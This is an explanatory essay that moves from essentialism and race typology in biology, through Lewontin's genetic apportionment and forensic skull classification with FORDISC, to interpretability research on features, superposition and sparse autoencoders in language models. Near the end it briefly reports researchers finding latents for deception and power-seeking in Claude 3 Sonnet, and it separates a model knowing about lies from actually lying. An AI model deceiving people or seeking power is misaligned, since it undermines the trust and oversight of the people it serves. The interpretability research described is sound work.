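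Historians have since argued that Mayr's typologist is partly a caricature. In *The Creation of the Essentialism Story* (2006), Mary Winsor argued that Mayr, the zoologist Arthur Cain and the philosopher David Hull together created the belief that naturalists before Darwin were committed to unchanging essences. She found that, in practice, many of those naturalists grouped specimens by overall resemblance to good examples and tolerated exceptions. Ron Amundson, a philosopher and historian of biology, defended the nineteenth-century anatomists who wrote about "unity of type". They had noticed that very different animals share a body plan, and Darwin used their findings as evidence of common descent.

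The history of skull measurement partly supports the critics. Blumenbach, who worked well before Darwin, insisted that his five varieties shaded into one another, while Hooton and Coon were still sorting people into types long after Darwin. Sergi doesn't fit Mayr's description neatly either. He attacked averages as vigorously as any population thinker, but because he thought they concealed the true types. Distrusting averages is therefore not enough to make someone a population thinker, since it also matters how they explain the variation.

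### Sober's natural state

The philosopher Elliott Sober made that the central question in *Evolution, Population Thinking, and Essentialism* (1980). He thought the usual arguments dismissed essences too quickly. Some critics said that species cannot have essences because one species evolves into another. But one chemical element can turn into another by radioactive decay, and chemists still explain an element's behavior by the number of protons in its atoms. Others said that the boundaries between species are vague, but an essence could have vague boundaries too. By this standard, the gradual change of a trait along a cline is not a serious objection to racial types. The crossing of clines is more damaging, because it shows that the traits an essence was supposed to tie together vary separately.

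Sober saw essentialism as a scientific theory that could have turned out to be true. He called it the natural state model and traced it to Aristotle. In this model, every kind of thing has a state that it reaches if nothing interferes, and interfering forces explain the exceptions. Newton's physics has a similar structure. A body with no force acting on it keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. Nobody has ever seen such a body, but physicists need the idea to calculate how far each force pushes a real body off that line.

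Applied to living things, the model implies that each species has a natural form and that individuals vary because something has interfered with their development. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet took this view of people. He noticed that the chest measurements of Scottish soldiers followed the same bell curve as repeated measurements of one object, and he treated the differences between the soldiers as errors in copying a single average man. Ripley explained departures from his ideal types in the same way, by environment, mixture and chance, except that he could not calculate how far any of these forces should have moved a person from the type.

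According to Sober, this theory failed because biologists found that they could explain variation without it. Francis Galton, Pearson's mentor, also used the bell curve, but he explained differences among children by differences among their parents, so he did not need to treat the children as departures from an average man. Genetics then did away with the idea that each individual has a natural state toward which it develops. Plants with the same genes grow to different heights depending on how wet the soil is, and nothing in genetics singles out one of those heights as the one the plant was meant to have.

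Mayr had written as if only individuals were real. Sober disagreed on this point, noting that biologists also explain things by the properties of whole populations, such as how much their members vary. In this view, the variation in a population needs explaining and can also help explain other things.

The idea of a natural state would add little to the study of Boas's Sicilian children. A typologist would have to decide whether the children born in Europe or those born in the United States had the true Sicilian head, and attribute the other form to interference. Jantz and Logan could look for causes of the difference without making that choice.

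## Variation within groups and what skulls can still show, 1972 to 2026

In 1972, Richard Lewontin, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, estimated how much human genetic variation lies between populations and how much lies within them. By his own account, he did much of the arithmetic on a bus to a lecture, using books of published gene frequencies and a table of logarithms. Novembre (2022), in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity*, quotes him explaining that he took the bus because he was afraid to fly.

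### Seventeen genes and seven races

Lewontin (1972), in *The Apportionment of Human Diversity*, suspected that people overestimate racial differences because they defined the races by skin colour, hair and the shapes of noses and lips. People are used to noticing these traits when telling each other apart. Anyone who compares the races on the same traits will find large differences. Lewontin instead used 17 genes for blood groups, blood proteins and enzymes, whose effects people can't see.

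He took his measure of diversity from information theory. For a gene with two forms, the measure is 0 if everybody carries the same form and 1 if the two are equally common. Suppose the first form makes up 70 per cent of the copies in one population and 30 per cent in another. Each population then has a diversity of 0.88. Pooling them in equal numbers gives a 50:50 mixture, which has a diversity of 1. So 88 per cent of the total diversity is within the populations, and the other 12 per cent comes from the difference between them.

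Lewontin did this calculation at two levels, for the populations within each of seven "races" and for the races within the species. On average, 85.4 per cent of the diversity lay within populations, 8.3 per cent between populations of the same race and 6.3 per cent between races. The share within populations varied a good deal from gene to gene, and for the Duffy blood group it was only 63.6 per cent. He concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance" and that nothing justified continuing it.

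He was open about the choices he had made himself. He counted every population equally, however small, which he thought exaggerated the differences between groups. He mostly kept the conventional races, but found no objective place to draw a line between, for example, South American Indians and Papuans, with Polynesians and Melanesians in between. He also noted that anyone could increase the share of variation between races by recognizing more of them, to the absurd point where every population is its own race.

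The 85 per cent figure has nevertheless held up well, with later estimates mostly between 80 and 95 per cent. Edge, Ramachandran and Rosenberg (2022), in *Celebrating 50 years since Lewontin's apportionment of human diversity*, find this perhaps remarkable, given how few genes Lewontin had data on. Estimates of the share of variation between races are less stable, and one later study put it at 12 per cent, about twice Lewontin's figure.

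The anthropologist John Relethford made similar calculations for skull measurements in 1994 and 2002. For a measurement such as head length, the calculation uses variance instead of Lewontin's diversity, comparing how far people differ from the average of their own population with how far they differ from the average of everybody. *Understanding Race and Human Variation* (Ousley, Jantz and Freid, 2009) reports that Relethford's results for skulls were similar to Lewontin's for genes, with most of the variation within populations. Skin colour, by contrast, is one of the least representative traits for judging human differences. Novembre reports that Relethford found 91 per cent of its variance between populations, presumably because natural selection has pushed it in different directions in different climates.

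*Multivariate apportionment of global human craniometric diversity* (2004) separated skull shape into several independent components and found that some of them differ more between regions than most genes do.

### Edwards's hundred genes

In *Human genetic diversity*, Edwards (2003) accepted Lewontin's percentages but rejected his conclusion. He used two imaginary populations like the ones above, with a gene form at a frequency of 30 per cent in one and 70 per cent in the other. Measured by variance, 84 per cent of the variation is within the populations, close to Lewontin's figure. Someone who guesses a person's population from this one gene will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

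Suppose there are 100 such genes. People in the first population carry the form at 30 genes on average, and people in the second at 70, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 in both. The halfway point, 50, is more than four standard deviations from either average, so almost nobody is on the wrong side of it. Yet 84 per cent of the variation at each gene is still within the populations.

Edwards wrote that Lewontin had overlooked the correlations between genes. Within each of Edwards's populations the genes are independent, but they become correlated when the two populations are pooled. In the pooled group, half the people carry the form at any given gene, but someone who carries it at one gene probably comes from the second population, and so has a 58 per cent chance of carrying it at the next. Over many genes, these weak associations add up enough for a researcher who doesn't know who belongs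 where to recover the two populations, because two people from the same population match at 58 genes on average and two from different populations at only 42.

Novembre thinks that Lewontin and Edwards were answering different questions, and he is right about most of the dispute. Lewontin asked how much knowing a person's race helps predict which form of a typical gene that person carries. His figure of 6.3 per cent means that race supplies, on average, about a sixteenth of the information needed. Edwards asked whether many genes together can identify a person's population. They can, and several geneticists had already made this point against Lewontin in the 1970s.

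Edwards was correcting a real mistake, though. By 2003, journalists were citing the 85 per cent figure as proof that nobody can predict a person's race from their genes, which doesn't follow. He also thought it dangerous to base the moral equality of human beings on their biological similarity, because any difference found later would become an argument against equality.

Lewontin had no reason to deny that sorting is possible. In a 1960 textbook, he, George Gaylord Simpson and Anne Roe explained that no two real populations have exactly the same average, so anyone who takes enough measurements can always establish a difference. They concluded that a biologist has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

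### One index or sixteen measurements

Boas's data on immigrants show how well a single skull measurement sorts people. Among children born in Europe, the cephalic index averaged 84.61 for East European Jews and 78.95 for Sicilians. A published standard error of 0.10 for an average over 1,159 people implies a standard deviation within a group of about 3.4 points (0.10 × √1,159).

Suppose there are equal numbers of Jewish and Sicilian children, and the index has that spread and a bell-shaped distribution in each group. The best dividing line is the midpoint, 81.78, which is 2.83 points, or 0.83 standard deviations, from either average. About 20 per cent of each group would fall on the wrong side, even though these two groups were among the furthest apart in Boas's study.

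The rule is less accurate in New York, where the averages for American-born children were 82.94 and 80.31, much closer to the dividing line. If the spread is the same, the rule misplaces about 35 per cent of these children, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Several measurements together can do much better than the index, even if each alone does worse. Suppose two equally large groups differ by one standard deviation on each of several traits, and that the traits vary independently within the groups. Each group's average is then half a standard deviation from the overall average. The difference between the groups contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance of each trait, and variation within the groups contributes 1. The share of variance within groups is therefore 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, for every trait.

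To combine the traits, one adds up the measurements and compares the total with the midpoint. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance between the groups grows with the square root of the number of traits:

| Number of traits | Distance between the groups, in standard deviations | Variation within groups, for each trait | People misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 4 | 2 | 80% | 16% |
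| 9 | 3 | 80% | 7% |
| 16 | 4 | 80% | 2% |

In the example of the Jewish and Sicilian children, about 59 per cent of the variation in the index is within the groups, and sorting by the index misplaces 20 per cent of the children. Here 80 per cent of the variation in each trait is within the groups, but sorting by sixteen traits misplaces 2 per cent. The share of variation within groups is therefore a poor guide to how well several traits together can sort people.

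Real skull measurements are not independent. Martínez-Abadías, Mitteroecker and colleagues (2012), in *The Developmental Basis of Quantitative Craniofacial Variation in Humans and Mice*, describe the skull as highly integrated, with a few processes such as brain growth affecting many parts at once. If every pair of *k* traits has the same correlation *r* within the groups, and one group is larger on all of them, the squared distance is

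D² = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If traits have a correlation of 0.3, sixteen of them misplace about 20 per cent of people, compared with 2 per cent if they are uncorrelated, and adding more traits can't reduce the error below 18 per cent. Correlation can also make two groups easier to tell apart when they differ in a way that runs against the usual pattern, as with Mahalanobis's noses and faces. Finding the net effect requires measurements of real skulls.

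### Howells's skulls and FORDISC

The American anthropologist W. W. Howells collected the measurements most widely used for this purpose. They cover 2,504 people from 28 populations, including medieval and modern ones, from Norway to Tasmania. Ousley and colleagues report that the data are free of differences between observers, a problem that had troubled anthropologists since the time of Flower and Turner.

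Richard Jantz, who had disputed Boas's results, and Stephen Ousley wrote FORDISC, a program that compares an unidentified skull with reference groups like Howells's. It calculates the weighted sums of measurements that best separate the groups, then assigns the skull to the group whose average is nearest by Mahalanobis's distance. Police and medical examiners want this estimate because missing-person reports usually give a person's race.

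Ousley and colleagues tested the method by classifying each skull with sums calculated from all the others. With 10 measurements, they assigned half of the men's skulls in Howells's data to the right population and 70 per cent to the right region. With the best 24, these figures rose to 74 and 89 per cent. Guessing would have put less than 4 per cent in the right population. Two of the researchers wrote the program and so had an interest in the result, but bias is unlikely to explain a margin this large.

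Skulls can indicate ancestry because neighbouring populations have exchanged more people than distant ones. *Global Geometric Morphometric Analyses of the Human Pelvis* (2013) reports that differences in skull form largely match differences in genes that selection has not affected. But ancestry isn't the only influence. *Complex Nature of Hominin Dispersals* (Ross and Ubelaker, 2019) compared 257 skulls from the Americas that predate European contact. Their shape mostly followed geography, but it was also weakly correlated with altitude and climate.

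FORDISC can only assign a skull to one of the groups in its reference data. *Evaluation of ancestry from human skeletal remains*, a 2019 review, notes that the program cannot identify a person's home region if that region is missing from the data. Ousley and his colleagues have warned that the method will classify any set of measurements, even those of a soccer ball. The program therefore gives two probabilities. The posterior probability is the chance that the skull belongs to a particular group, assuming that it belongs to one of the reference groups. The typicality shows how unusual the skull would be for that group. A soccer ball could have a high posterior probability for some population, but its typicality should be close to zero.

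Critics have found the program much less reliable than its designers have. In 2005, Williams and colleagues used it on 42 ancient Nubian skulls, expecting them to match Howells's Egyptians, and got matches as far away as Japan and Australia. Ousley and colleagues suspected measurement errors and cited another study, of 237 Nubian skulls, in which 60 per cent were nearest to the Egyptians and 77 per cent were nearest to one of the African groups. That is far better than chance, but it still puts nearly a quarter of the skulls on the wrong continent.

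In 2009, Elliott and Collard tested the program on skulls from five of Howells's own populations and reported very poor results. The program's defenders replied that Elliott and Collard had misunderstood the posterior probabilities. The objection is reasonable in principle, because with 28 groups to choose from, a skull that resembles several neighbouring populations may have a low posterior probability for each, even if the most likely one is correct. But an investigator usually has one skull and no way to check the program's answer, so a low probability is a good reason not to rely on that answer.

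FORDISC can give misleading results when its data include no suitable group. *Diversity aboard a Tudor warship* reports that FORDISC placed a sailor from the *Mary Rose*, an English warship that sank in 1545, closest to modern Hispanic men in its American data, with a posterior probability of 0.61 and a typicality of 0.82. Two methods that use visible features of the skull instead of measurements classified him as Black. The high typicality means that his skull would not be unusual for a Hispanic man, but he didn't belong to a modern American population.

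Mixed ancestry causes similar trouble. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, a review from July 2025, reports that AncesTrees, another program, usually classifies 93 per cent of skulls correctly, but only 48 to 70 per cent in a highly mixed group.

### Sorting people by region, tribe and date of birth

Ousley and colleagues' most useful results come from applying the same method to many different kinds of groups:

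| Groups compared | Measurements | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white American men | 19 | 97% |
| White American men born 1840–1890 and 1930–1980 | 10 | 96% |
| Japanese men from Nagasaki and from Tohoku | 25 | 94% |
| Arikara and Sioux women | 7 | 87% |
| Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese men | 25 | 80% |

The first row doesn't prove that the two American races are natural kinds, because the same argument would make white men born before 1890 a different race from their great-grandsons. Ousley and colleagues attribute the difference between the two periods largely to better living conditions, as Jantz had done with the changes he measured in American skulls. The two periods are useful categories for dating a skeleton, but nobody thinks each has its own essence.

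The results also depended on which groups they compared. They sorted Black, white, Chinese and Native American men with 96 per cent accuracy, which looks like support for the old continental races. When they replaced the Chinese men with Japanese men, accuracy fell to 84 per cent, because the method tended to confuse Japanese and Black men. This would be surprising if Chinese and Japanese men belonged to a single East Asian type.

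Finding groups among unlabelled skulls does not by itself show that the groups are natural kinds. Ousley and colleagues used a program that clusters skulls by similarity alone. When they asked for two clusters, 89 per cent of the Black men fell into one and 86 per cent of the white men into the other, although only 11 per cent of the total variation was between the clusters. But they had chosen the number of clusters and supplied skulls from only two groups. The program also put 81 per cent of Howells's northern Japanese in one cluster and 81 per cent of his southern Japanese in the other.

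They concluded that skull measurements could distinguish so many "races" that the concept is virtually meaningless, and they quoted Howells's version of Livingstone's slogan, "There are no races, only populations." Relethford reached a similar view in *Race and global patterns of phenotypic variation* (2009). He accepted that skulls from different parts of the world can be classified accurately, but he considered the number of races and the cut-offs between them arbitrary. He called race at best a "crude first-order approximation" to how human variation follows geography.

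History also explains the accuracy for Black and white Americans. Their ancestors came mostly from West Africa and Europe, respectively, and racism then kept the two groups largely apart. Sixteen states still had laws against interracial marriage in 1967. Researchers can therefore predict a social category from skulls fairly well in the United States, but the same categories might work badly in a country where people married differently.

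You can also learn little from accurate sorting about traits that nobody has measured. In the example with sixteen independent traits, an anthropologist can identify a person's group 98 per cent of the time. Suppose he uses the group to guess whether the person is above or below the overall average on a seventeenth trait. If the groups differ by one standard deviation on that trait too, he will be right about 69 per cent of the time, even if he knows the group for certain. If they don't differ, he will be right half the time. Sorting skulls more accurately won't show him whether they differ. Likewise, an accurate probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from a neural network's activations) doesn't show whether that property predicts others that nobody has measured. Typologists who inferred character from head form were making this kind of guess without having measured character in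 anybody.

### Whether to estimate ancestry at all

Forensic anthropologists have argued since 2020 about whether to keep estimating ancestry. In a letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*, Bethard and DiGangi called on their American colleagues to stop. The 2023 study *Investigating identification disparities in forensic anthropology casework* summarizes their reasons. They argued that the estimate might make it harder to identify the dead, because investigators might put less effort into a case once they think the person was Black. They also argued that sorting skeletons this way encourages people to believe that races are biological types.

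Other forensic anthropologists defended the practice. According to *On the persistence of race*, a 2022 study of forensic work, they agreed that the race concept is "far too simple for human biological variation". But they argued that skeletal features can still predict the social group a person probably belonged to, which helps to narrow a search. Bethard and DiGangi replied with a longer article, describing the scoring of visible skull features as "a racist harm hiding in plain sight". They objected that this method relies on typological assumptions instead of research into how the features are inherited.

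Ousley and colleagues' figures support the defenders on accuracy, at least for the populations studied, but they don't resolve either of Bethard and DiGangi's original objections. If the police neglect cases with Black victims, a correct estimate could do more harm than a wrong one. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to study what happens to cases after the anthropologist's report. The second objection is about how people understand the estimate. An anthropologist who writes "Black, 97 per cent" may give the police an accurate prediction and still leave them with a false idea of what it means.

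Ross and Williams proposed a less drastic change in *Ancestry Studies in Forensic Anthropology* (2021). They note that officials often confuse ancestry with social race. They want anthropologists to estimate "population affinity", meaning a person's similarity to particular populations, and to consider how evolution and culture shaped those populations. *Overcoming Systemic Barriers in US Forensic Anthropology Education* (June 2025) repeats their argument that continental categories ignore the diversity within and between continents.

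The new term has caught on to some extent. *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology*, a South African review from May 2025, describes a shift in skull measurement from sorting people into types to estimating probabilities for groups. It also points out that FORDISC's databank, which now covers more than 16,000 people, is largely North American. If the databank has no sample from the place where someone lived, the program will still assign that person to the group with the closest measurements, whether the anthropologist calls the result race, ancestry or population affinity.

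## How features became the units of neural network analysis, 2020 to 2024

FORDISC can sort a skull only after somebody has chosen the reference groups. Researchers who wanted to analyze neural networks had a similar problem, because they had no list of parts to start from. Between 2020 and 2024, many of them chose features as their units of analysis. Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic model used in some of the best-known experiments, came out in March 2024, which is a long time ago in this field, but researchers still use the vocabulary of those years.

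### Cells and curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. A direction is a set of weights, one for each neuron in a layer, and a neuron is a unit that computes a single activation. *Zoom In* also claimed that features connect to form small working parts called circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

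Olah and colleagues modelled the list on three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of these, including the claim that the cell is the basic unit of living things. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues knew this but chose the comparison anyway, because they thought a strong claim could be worth stating even if it turned out false.

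Most of the researchers' examples came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons were active on curves of a particular orientation, and the evidence that they detect curves was unusually thorough. When the researchers generated images to make such a neuron as active as possible, they got curves. Artificial curves also activated it, but only near the expected orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. As they rotated an image, one neuron's activity gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation became active. Finally, in a test that had no equivalent in anthropologists' work, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation of how it works, and it behaved much like the original.

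The evidence for the third claim was thinner, and Olah and colleagues called it "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks, along with a less obvious feature, a detector for places where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They also explained that a correlation between neurons in two networks would not be enough, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs will often be active on the same photographs.

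### A neuron for cats and cars

Single neurons often made poor units of analysis. One neuron in InceptionV1 was active on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that Olah and colleagues generated for this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property common to all three. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their connections are hard to interpret, because a weight between two neurons with five meanings each could be there for any of 25 pairs of meanings.

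Language models have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

InceptionV1 also contained a clue to the cause. In one layer, a neuron detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread this information over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It uses fewer neurons and does little harm as long as few photographs show both a car and a dog.

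### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. They invented data with known features, and trained a network to squeeze the features into fewer numbers and then recover them:

h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the shorter list, W contains the weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

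In the simplest case, the network represents two features with one number, h. If the weights are 1 and −1 and the constants are zero, then h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h represents the first feature and a negative h represents the second. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, h is 0.8 and the network recovers both correctly. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5, h is 0.3, and the network incorrectly recovers 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second.

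Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, at least one is present in 9.75 per cent of inputs and both are present in 0.25 per cent. The method therefore fails on about one in 39 of the inputs that contain at least one of the features. If each is present in half of all inputs, it fails on one in three.

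Accordingly, when features were common, the toy networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks first stored them in opposite pairs, as in the example, and then in more elaborate arrangements. Larger layers can store far more features this way. A layer with 500 neurons has only 500 directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and features stored along these interfere only slightly.

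The superposition hypothesis is that real networks do the same. Polysemantic neurons are evidence for it, but Bricken and colleagues showed with a small calculation that they could have another cause. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for the first kind, the network can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its prediction evenly among three words. Its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the neuron with two meanings, although this network has no superposition. As recently as November 2026, *Understanding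 AI from the Inside* described superposition in large language models as "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, a layer has more features than neurons, and only a few are present at once. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions that fit this description. Several groups tried the method at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) expresses the hope that the method can "recover the network's features", which assumes that the network has features to recover.

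Researchers call the autoencoder's units latents. The autoencoder handles each list of activations x in two steps:

1. It encodes the activations. Each latent takes a weighted sum of them, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ).
2. It rebuilds the activations. Each latent has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the autoencoder multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

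Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second part is a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents for every input, and none of them would need to mean anything.

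Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a trained autoencoder has three latents. For the activations (3, 4), it calculates:

| Latent | Weighted sum plus constant | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 4 − 1.5 × 3 = −0.5 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Only latent 3 is active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. With the same weights, (1, 0) activates only latent 1 and (0, 1) activates only latent 2, so the autoencoder has a separate latent for each of three directions, even though each input is only two numbers.

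It could also have rebuilt (3, 4) by giving latent 1 a value of 3 and latent 2 a value of 4. The squared error would again be zero, but the latents would add up to 7 instead of 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with latents 1 and 2, and 0.5 with latent 3. Setting latent 3 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 in squared error but lowers the total loss to 0.4975. This known fault of the method, called shrinkage, makes latents systematically too small.

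The preference for latent 3 does not depend on how the network uses its activations. Suppose the first activation tracks the word "the" and the second tracks writing about physics. Latent 3 then stands for "the" in physics, even if the network always keeps the two properties separate. In one of their larger autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that were active mainly on "the" in different contexts. They acknowledged that the penalty might be producing these latents, but thought the network probably does use some such combinations, because they help it predict the next word more precisely.

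Their language model had one layer of 512 neurons, and they concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token (a word or word fragment). The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, so up to 35 per cent may have been missing. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the latents were never active on a sample of ten million tokens.

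Both Anthropic papers call the latents "features", a word that already meant something the original network represents. The word therefore came to mean a unit of the second network as well, before anyone had checked whether a given latent corresponded to anything the original network uses.

### Labels from the strongest examples

To find out what a latent means, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages on which the latent is most active. If those passages are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, they label the latent "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 passages. When there are millions of latents, researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They can then check a label by having the language model use it to predict how active the latent will be on new text.

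Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only the examples that activate them most strongly. Their Arabic latent also fits its label less well when it is weakly active. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of all tokens, 98 per cent of those on which the latent was strongly active, and 25 per cent of those on which it was barely active. The last figure is still nearly 200 times the base rate, so the label is informative even at weak activations, although it is wrong for three in four of those tokens.

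The Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues suggested that the model might use weak activity to represent related ideas or low confidence, that the autoencoder might have failed to separate two features, or that the label might be slightly wrong. They were not too worried, because strong activity affects the output most. Focusing on strong activity is sensible, but it leaves open which explanation is right.

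To make the comparison fairer, Bricken and colleagues had one author score latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activity. A score above 8 meant the examples were quite easy to interpret. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so the scorer couldn't even guess what a typical neuron stood for. The sample of 162 latents and neurons was small, but the difference was very large.

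Labels based on strong examples also omit the relevant text on which a latent is inactive. The Arabic latent was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", where another latent was active. Such gaps are easy to find for a script with its own characters. Finding them for an abstract topic requires a fair sample of all the text on that topic, which Templeton and colleagues had no good way to get. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge latent was active on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

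A label can also be true but too broad. Bricken and colleagues found three latents that could all be labeled "base64", a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. One responded more to the letters and another to the digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the examples that activated it most strongly and found ordinary text in them.

### Changing the activations

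An autoencoder learns only from the activations of one layer, without information about what the network does with them afterwards. If a latent affects the output in a way consistent with its label, that is therefore fairly independent evidence that the network uses the latent's direction. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. Holding the latent at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of ordinary numbers.

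The researchers also tried the method on a network that had learned nothing, made by shuffling the trained network's weights. The autoencoder still found latents, many of them for single words, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. This suggests that the more interesting latents depend on what the network has learned, not only on patterns in the text.

In their most detailed case, Templeton and colleagues examined a latent they labelled as errors in code. They began with a short program for adding two numbers in which "right" was misspelled "rihgt". The latent was active on this misspelling in three programming languages but not in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero and other errors that involve no misspelling, so "typos in code" would have been too narrow a label.

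When they raised the latent's value to three times its normal maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they pushed it far below zero, the model gave the output the faulty program would have produced without the mistake. They also changed a latent for addition. The model was then asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

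These results would be hard to explain if the labels were arbitrary. But the researchers often set the latents to three, five or ten times the highest value they had observed. At ten times its maximum, the bridge latent made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the direction can push the output towards bridges, but it is weaker evidence of how the model uses the direction at normal values.

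Removing a latent that is already active is a better test of how the model normally uses it. Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, which is Sacramento. The five latents whose removal affected this answer most related to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. When the sentence was about the team's biggest rival instead, the latents for California and Los Angeles mattered little, as one would expect. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and say that other sentences gave less tidy results.

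The Bryant example also shows that a latent's activity is a poor guide to its importance. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal had the most effect, and the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activity. A researcher who read only the labels of the most active latents would have missed most of the steps to the answer.

### Similar latents in two networks

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether features recur when a model is retrained. They trained their small language model twice on the same text, from different random starting points, and then trained an autoencoder on each version. They matched each latent in the first autoencoder to the latent in the second whose activity correlated with it most closely. The correlation was 0.91 for the Arabic latent, and the median was 0.72 for all latents, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

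Latents therefore recurred better than neurons. Arabic script is an easy case, though, because its characters set it apart from other text in any network. A correlation of 0.72 means one latent accounts for about half the variance in the other (0.72² is 0.52), and half the latents had a worse match than that. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the poor matches might arise because the autoencoders divided similar material differently, or because the two networks learned different features. Other researchers have since examined the first possibility by repeating the analysis on a single network.

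The two networks also had the same design and had learned from the same text. Bricken and colleagues call features shared by two such networks the most minimal kind of universality one could hope for. They thought some features recur more widely, because other researchers had reported similar ones in quite different networks, including units for base64, German and French. But this is mostly a comparison of descriptions, like Sergi's when he took encouragement from Meigs's list of skull forms, and two units labelled "French" might be active on rather different text.

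### What the researchers claimed

Readers could easily overstate the belief in features that these researchers expressed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, has the strongest wording. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary of the 2023 paper for a wider audience, has the most modest.

| Work | What features are | How it qualifies this |
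|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* | units that "cannot be further disentangled into simpler, distinct factors" | the notion is "central yet elusive" |
| Olah and colleagues | "the fundamental unit of neural networks" | the claims are "deliberately speculative" |
| Elhage and colleagues | the "ground truth" of their toy networks | "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" |
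| Bricken and colleagues | possibly "just a convenient post-hoc description" | they take "an agnostic position" |
| Templeton and colleagues | part of "a pragmatically useful theory" | it "still isn't that tested" |
| Anthropic | "better units of analysis than individual neurons" | |

Only the review defines features as indivisible, and a definition doesn't show that networks contain such units. Its comparison of features to cells is odd, because cells have parts. Olah and colleagues called features fundamental but did not call them indivisible. Their glossary defines a feature as a number calculated from the input and allows for polysemantic features, which have several unrelated meanings.

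Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define a feature. They considered three definitions and preferred to define it as a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They did not insist on this definition because they thought it unwise to commit to one too early.

Bricken and colleagues were less neutral than the table suggests. They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would find an ideal set of "true features", and they thought their comparison of two networks suggested that features have "some existence beyond individual models". But they also considered that some features might form continuous families, such as curves at every angle, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

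Templeton and colleagues were particularly careful about inferring a model's behaviour from the labels given to its latents. They found latents for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but wrote that these should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model was. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". A model trained on many stories about betrayal will probably represent betrayal in some way. They added that they had not shown any of the latents to be useful for safety.

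### Features that nobody has a word for

Even if networks have natural units, these need not match human concepts, but some definitions of a feature require a match. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, defines features as directions that correspond to "interpretable concepts". By this definition, a direction that a network relies on but nobody can describe is not a feature, so a complete list of features could still leave out much of what the network does.

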